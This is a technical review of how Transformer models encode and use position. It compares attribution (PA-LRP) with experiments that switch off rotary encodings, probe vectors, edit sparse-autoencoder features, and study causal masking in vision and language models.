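A better test would give a rotary model many sentence pairs such as "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog", ask who did the biting, and keep the pairs for which the model's answer changes. For comparison, it would include pairs such as "The dog and the man slept" and "The man and the dog slept", with a question whose answer stays the same. Position should receive a larger share of the relevance in the first group. PA-LRP may have trouble passing because its half split ignores what a rotation does.

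## Tests that switch off position inside the model

Researchers can also leave every token in place and disable the positional encoding inside the network. A rotation is easy to disable, because replacing its matrix with the identity leaves the query or key unrotated and changes nothing else in that layer. If predictions get worse, the model was relying on the rotation. Such experiments give some support to PA-LRP's separate sink for each layer, because rotary models compute position repeatedly across layers. But they also suggest that much of the credit given to rotations doesn't reflect position, and that language models get some positional information from a source PA-LRP doesn't score.

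### Measuring position in a network's vectors

In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) compared four image Transformers that use learned position encodings with four that use rotary ones. All eight divide an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. In each head of the rotary models, half of the planes rotate by an angle that depends on the patch's row, and the other half rotate by an angle that depends on its column.

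If a network's vectors represent location, patches that are close together should have similar vectors. The study's main measure, the spatial similarity–distance correlation (SSDC), tests this. For every pair of patches, it compares the similarity of their vectors with their closeness on the grid. A value near 1 means nearer patches consistently have more similar vectors, and a value near 0 means similarity is unrelated to distance.

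Neighbouring patches often have similar content, such as sky, so Mannes and colleagues shuffle the contents of the patches before the first layer and leave the positional signal in place. Any spatial structure that remains must come from position.

They also train linear probes on the same vectors to predict which of the 196 grid positions a patch occupies, where guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. Probe accuracy and the SSDC diverged in a test on DeiT-III, a successor to the DeiT models. When the researchers randomly reassigned its learned position vectors to different patches, a probe early in the network still identified 99.7% of positions, because each position still had its own fixed vector. But the SSDC fell to about zero, since neighbouring positions no longer had similar vectors, and the model's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 84.6% to 32.1%.

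Reassigning the position vectors is equivalent to shuffling the patches, so the 52 points measure how much the arrangement of the patches matters. Bakish and colleagues' method gave position only 9.22% of the relevance in DeiT Base. That is a different quantity from a different model, but the comparison suggests that a small share of relevance does not necessarily mean a small effect on the answer.

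### About twenty features for row and column

Mannes and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find where the models with learned encodings store position information. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Here the dictionary had 3,840 features, and each vector could use 64 of them. They trained one autoencoder for each model on the vectors entering the third layer, and selected the features that responded most strongly to a particular row or column.

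This gave 18 to 24 features per model, with 20 in the main model, a supervised classifier. Nine of the ten row features each covered one or two adjacent rows, and nine of the ten column features each covered one or two adjacent columns. Together they covered the grid in order. They responded to the same rows or columns whether the picture showed cockatoos or a volcano.

Setting the 20 features to zero reduced the position probe's accuracy from 99.7% to 22.9%, while setting 20 random features to zero left it at 99.1%. When the researchers removed only the row features, a probe for the row got much worse, but a probe for the column hardly changed. Position information did not reappear in any later layer. This fits how these models are built, with position added only once, before the first layer, so one positional sink at the input is enough.

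The researchers next tested whether classification depends on these features by exchanging them between patches without changing the picture. Features taken from the same patch in another image still indicate the right position, while those taken from another patch in the same image indicate the wrong one. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet pictures that three of the models classified correctly. It omits the fourth, DINO, because it has no classifier.

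| Edit to the positional features | Supervised | AugReg | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| Exchanged with the same patch of another image | 80.8 | 77.9 | 80.7 |
| Exchanged with another patch of the same image | 56.0 | 53.7 | 49.3 |
| Set to zero | 61.5 | 56.6 | 65.2 |
| Similarly active features without position set to zero | 76.6 | 75.3 | 79.1 |

Scrambling the features between patches lowered accuracy by 24 to 31 points more than exchanging them between images. For one picture, scrambling changed the model's answer from a coffee pot to a water jug. The researchers selected the features only by where they responded, without looking at their effect on accuracy, so the selection can't explain the result.

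In all three models, giving the wrong position did more damage than giving no position. The measured importance of position therefore depends on what replaces it, just as the integrated gradients score depended on the choice of reference.

These features might also avoid the problem that a constant can be moved between the token table and the position table. They depend only on the sum of the two, so moving the constant would not change the relevance assigned to them. However, the autoencoder misses some of the positional information. When Mannes and colleagues kept the positional features at zero but added back what the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, the probe recovered to between 57% and 93%.

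### Rotary models rebuild position

The rotary models had no comparable features, and the autoencoders were unreliable on them. In one model, passing unedited vectors through the autoencoder raised the SSDC by up to 0.21. Mannes and colleagues therefore edited the rotations directly. With every rotation off, the SSDC fell to between 0.011 and 0.018, and the probes did no better than chance. With only the row rotations off, the row probe fell to chance, while the column probe stayed within seven points of its normal accuracy.

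The researchers then switched off all rotations in the first six of the twelve layers and left them on in the rest. By the last layer, the models had regained 50% to 71% of the spatial structure that they would have lost with every rotation off. Accuracy recovered in part too:

| ImageNet accuracy | Naver ViT-B | Naver ViT-S | reg1-gap ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rotations on | 84.6 | 81.3 | 83.9 |
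| Off in the first six layers | 70.5 | 48.7 | 56.3 |
| Off in every layer | 38.8 | 24.0 | 29.5 |

The rotations add about 46 points to the first model's accuracy, and those in the last six layers alone add 32. In the other two models, the rotations in the last six layers alone produce a little under half of the gain. So an attribution method for rotary models that recorded position only in the first layer would miss much of position's effect.

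Models also differ in which layers produce the most spatial structure. In Naver ViT-B, the first six layers alone produced 48% of the normal amount, and the last six alone produced 71%. In DINOv3, the first six produced 85% and the last six 50%.

Much of the rebuilding of position depends on a few heads, most of which restore mainly rows or mainly columns. With rotations already off in the first six layers, also disabling them in the most important head of the last six layers lowered accuracy by a further 4.3 points in Naver ViT-B, 7.6 in Naver ViT-S and 5.7 in reg1-gap. In the intact models, disabling the same head's rotations lowered accuracy by only 0.5, 1.2 and 0.4 points, because the early layers had already supplied the position information.

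A rotation affects attention only through the distance between two patches, yet the probes could read a patch's absolute row and column. The models get this from the edge of the picture, where a patch has neighbours on one side only. After four layers, the probes correctly located 95–100% of edge patches but only 14–56% of those in the middle. The special tokens that precede the patches have no place on the grid, so they could also have been a source of position. When the researchers prevented patches from attending to these tokens, the probes still correctly located 72–91% of edge patches. A central patch therefore gets its location from other patches over several layers, through the rotations of many tokens.

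### One model with both encodings

A ninth model uses both learned position vectors and rotations. Without the rotations, its spatial structure stayed close to normal through the first half of the network and then collapsed. Without the position vectors, the structure started at zero and reached its normal level by the last layer. The position vectors therefore supply structure early in the network and the rotations supply it later, so an attribution method would need a sink at the input as well as sinks in the layers.

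The results from this model are also the clearest reason to be cautious about probes. Switching off its rotations raised the probe's accuracy on exact position from 85.1% to 88.6% but lowered classification accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%. The position information was still there, but the classifier could no longer use it well.

Mannes and colleagues state several limits. They edited features in one group of models and rotations in the other, so effect sizes aren't comparable between the groups. Only one pair of models, DeiT-III and Naver ViT-B, shares a training recipe. All the models are small or medium-sized, and the main tests used pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. At 320 by 320, the SSDC became less sensitive. In the rebuilding tests, "one head" means the head with the same number in each of six layers, and they could not explain what these heads compute. These image Transformers also have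 no causal mask, which is another reason for caution in applying the results to language models.

### Removing rotations from one layer at a time

Liu, Kong and Liu (2026), in *Where Position Matters*, ran a similar test on four language models. For each of the 136 layers in these models, they replaced the rotations with the identity in that layer alone and measured the rise in loss on the same 500 texts. A higher loss means the model predicts the next token less well.

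The next table shows the share of the summed rises in loss that came from the first quarter and the last quarter of each network. If every layer mattered equally, each entry would be 25%.

| Model | First quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 79.6% | 6.7% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 79.2% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 55.4% | 24.6% |

In LLaMA-2-7B, the second layer alone accounts for 40.7% of the model's total. Each model's shares are relative to its own total, so they don't show which model depends most on its rotations. The totals leave out layers where removing the rotations lowered the loss.

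A large rise for an early layer doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses position mostly there, because an error in an early layer also affects every layer above it. The image models also showed that removing one rotation can have little visible effect if others supply the same information. A flat profile in the later layers could therefore mean that the model can do without the rotation in any one of them as long as the others keep theirs.

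The profiles support keeping a separate record of positional relevance for each layer, as PA-LRP does, because the layers differ greatly and a single sink would hide the differences. But they don't support PA-LRP's next step, which adds the positive parts from all layers into one number per token. They also don't support the half split, which would assign a rotation half of the relevance that reaches it whether or not removing the rotation changed the loss.

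One could test PA-LRP directly against these results, because Bakish and colleagues also used LLaMA-2 7B, though fine-tuned on film reviews. If the relevance in the 32 layers' sinks, averaged over many texts, peaked at the second layer and was low in the last quarter of the layers, that would be good evidence that the sinks measure something about position. A more even spread would suggest that they mainly measure how much relevance passes through attention. Neither group reports this comparison.

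Liu and colleagues also switched rotations off in only some of a layer's planes. In LLaMA-2-7B, rotating half of the planes in the first layer recovered 97% of the benefit. The second layer recovered only 3% with half of its planes rotating, but 99% with three quarters. A few particular planes seem to matter a great deal in the second layer, so a score for the whole rotation matrix leaves out important differences between planes.

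Rotations are not always most important in the early layers, so the profile of LLaMA-2-7B is not a general property of rotary encoding. Liu and colleagues trained new models with rotations in only half of the layers, which they chose using a related measurement taken a tenth of the way through a reference model's training. In their 28-layer model with ordinary attention, the chosen layers were the 11th and the 15th to 27th. This model reached a loss of 2.758, against 2.785 for a model with rotations in every layer. The gain is uncertain, because a third design, with half of the planes rotating in every layer, had a loss of 2.797 in one group of training runs and 2.736 in another. Even so, the model with no rotations in its first ten layers performed about as well as the one with rotations in every layer.

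### Fast rotations and slow ones

*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) examines how the language model Gemma 7B uses the fast and slow planes of its rotary encoding.

"Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?" first rejects the common explanation that rotary encoding works by making attention fade with distance. Attention does fade if every query and key is the same vector. But with random queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance. And for any query and any distance, some key makes the attention weight largest at exactly that distance.

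Some heads in Gemma use this to attend to a fixed place. Suppose that every token has the key (1, 0) in the fastest plane, which turns by one radian per token, and that every query is the same vector turned by one radian, so that it lines up with the key of the previous token. At a distance of Δ the dot product is cos(Δ − 1). Multiplied by 10 to make the head more selective, it gives these scores for a token and the three before it:

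| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5.4 | 10 | 5.4 | −4.2 |
| Attention weight | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

This choice doesn't depend on the contents of the tokens. Without the rotation, all four scores would be equal and each token would get a weight of 0.25. Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma's first layer that attends to the previous token, and one in the last layer that attends to the current token. They prove that a model without positional encodings can't construct such heads.

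Researchers knew of positional heads before rotary encoding existed. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models and called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. They ranked heads with LRP and found the positional ones among the most important. Then they trained the models to work with fewer and fewer heads. An English-to-Russian model lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, after 38 of its 48 encoder heads were removed, and heads with positional or grammatical roles were removed last. Attribution and removal therefore gave similar results about which heads mattered. But LRP scored whole heads, and the researchers had to examine the attention weights separately to show that some heads were positional.

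Most of Gemma's planes serve another purpose. Barbero and colleagues measured the length of the queries and keys in each plane, which limits how much the plane can add to an attention score. Averaged over ten Shakespeare quotations, the lengths were much greater in the slow planes than in the fast ones in every layer. The fast planes were most active in the first and last layers. They suspect that the slow planes carry meaning, because their angles change so little that a query and a key can match at almost any distance. With a base of 10,000, the slowest plane turns by about 0.1 radians over 1,000 tokens, which lowers the dot product of two aligned vectors by half a percent.

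One test used models with 2 billion parameters, trained with some of the slowest planes not rotating at all. Performance improved. If these planes work at least as well without rotating, credit assigned to their rotation can hardly reflect the use of position.

PA-LRP assigns half of the relevance in every plane to the rotation. That is arguably too little for a head that attends to the previous token, since position alone decides where it attends, and far too much for a head that matches meanings through slow planes. If most heads are of the second type, as the measurements on Gemma suggest, much of the relevance shown as positional in the heatmap comes from matching content. Reporting the relevance of fast and slow planes separately would be a simple improvement, but it would not correct the half split. The boundary between fast and slow would also depend on the length of the text, since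 even a slow plane turns noticeably over tens of thousands of tokens.

### Position without an encoding

*The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) lists masking and positional encodings as the two common ways to give a Transformer information about order. Most language models use both, but PA-LRP has sinks only for the positional encoding, not for masking.

A small example shows how a causal mask can reveal position. Suppose a text begins with a start token whose value is 1, all other tokens have a value of 0, and a head gives equal weight to every token the mask allows. At the first token, the head attends only to that token, so it outputs 1. At the second, it averages 1 and 0 and outputs 0.5. At the third it outputs 0.33, and at position i it outputs 1/i. Later layers can use this number as a signal of position.

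In this head, every attention score is zero, so AttnLRP's softmax rule assigns them no relevance, and none would reach a rotation. Any relevance the head passes to the input goes to the start token through its value. A heatmap would show the effect of position as an effect of that token's content.

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, showed that models can learn position without being given an encoding. They compared the perplexity of models with 1.3 billion parameters, where lower values mean better prediction. Perplexity was 13.10 without an encoding, 13.05 with learned vectors, 12.93 with sinusoidal ones and 12.51 with ALiBi. In the model without an encoding, a probe found no positional information at the start but detected it within four layers. By the middle of the network, the probe predicted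 positions about as well as in the model with learned vectors.

That model also used what it had learned about position. When the researchers shuffled the tokens before the one it had to predict, its loss rose from about 4 to about 11. To check the role of the causal mask, they trained models that can attend in both directions, as BERT does. Perplexity was 147 without a positional encoding and about 4 with one.

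The mask may also affect which tokens get credit. Each token can influence only the tokens after it, so early tokens can influence more of the text than late ones. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes how this biases attention towards earlier positions. Strong colours at the start of a heatmap may partly reflect this bias, even though the heatmap assigns the credit to tokens.

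Neither the mask nor rotary encoding can distinguish positions in a text that repeats one token. All values in the first layer are the same, so changing the attention weights has no effect, as in Bakish and colleagues' example of two tokens with equal values. The tokens' vectors therefore stay identical to one another through the whole network. *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) proves more generally that masking alone, or position in the attention scores alone, isn't enough for a Transformer to approximate every function in the class it studies, whereas position in the tokens' own vectors is. In practice, a start token or ordinary variety in the text makes the values differ. But a rotation can still affect the output only by changing how much weight attention gives to different contents, which is one reason its contribution is so hard to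 separate from theirs.

### Removing the encoding from a finished model

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, removed every rotation from trained models and then trained them a little further. They wanted the models to handle texts longer than those in their training data, where unfamiliar rotation angles cause problems.

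In one experiment, a model with half a billion parameters trained on 14 billion tokens with rotations, then on 2 billion without them. It matched the perplexity of a model that kept its rotations for all 16 billion tokens, and did better than a model that never had them. Rotations seem to help mainly during training. Without them, attention starts out almost uniform, and heads that attend to the current or previous token develop slowly.

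The method also worked on existing models. A 360-million-parameter version of SmolLM, originally trained on 600 billion tokens, regained over 95% of its performance after training on fewer than 5 billion more. With 20 billion tokens of training under the method, Llama2-7B's average score on three long-text tasks rose from 20.0 to 26.1, compared with 21.9 for the better of two standard ways to stretch the rotations.

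A model treated in this way has no positional encoding, so PA-LRP would assign position a share of zero. Yet these models answer questions and summarize documents, which they could hardly do without information about order. The share that an attribution method assigns to the encoding is therefore a poor measure of how much a language model relies on position.

The experiment doesn't show how much position information the original Llama2-7B got from its mask, because the extra training changed the weights. The new model may have learned to get from the mask what the original got from the rotations. Removing rotations without retraining, as Liu and colleagues did one layer at a time, leaves the weights unchanged, but it measures only what the mask and the remaining rotations can't replace.

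### What removing a part can't divide

Switching off a rotation shows how the output changes without it, which no attribution can show by itself. Most of these results are averages, however. The second layer of LLaMA-2-7B matters most over 500 texts, but a reader can't tell from this which word in a particular film review was influential because of its position.

Repeating the removal on a single prediction would not divide that prediction into separate contributions, because the effects of separate removals don't add up. In Naver ViT-B, switching off the rotations in the first six layers removed 29% of the spatial structure at the end of the network, switching them off in the last six removed 52%, and switching them off in all layers removed all of it. The remaining 19% belongs to neither half alone, since each half can partly replace the other. Any way of dividing it between them is a convention,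 as is the way an attribution method splits a product between a token and its position.

Attribution has the advantage that it can be applied to a single prediction of the intact model. PA-LRP can show how much relevance reached each token's rotation in each layer. In the image models, a head whose rotations can be removed with a loss of half a point may still have contributed a good deal that other heads could have supplied instead. An attribution can in principle measure that contribution, which a removal test would mostly miss.

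Researchers could use the two approaches to check each other. For a given text, they could disturb only the rotations at the tokens and layers with the highest positional relevance, then compare the change in the output with the change from disturbing the same number of other rotations. The identity would be a poor replacement for these rotations. Applying it to every token in a layer makes all distances zero, but applying it to a single token gives that token the attention scores it would have at the start of the text. It would be fairer to use rotations from several other positions and average the results, which would show what the token's actual position contributed.
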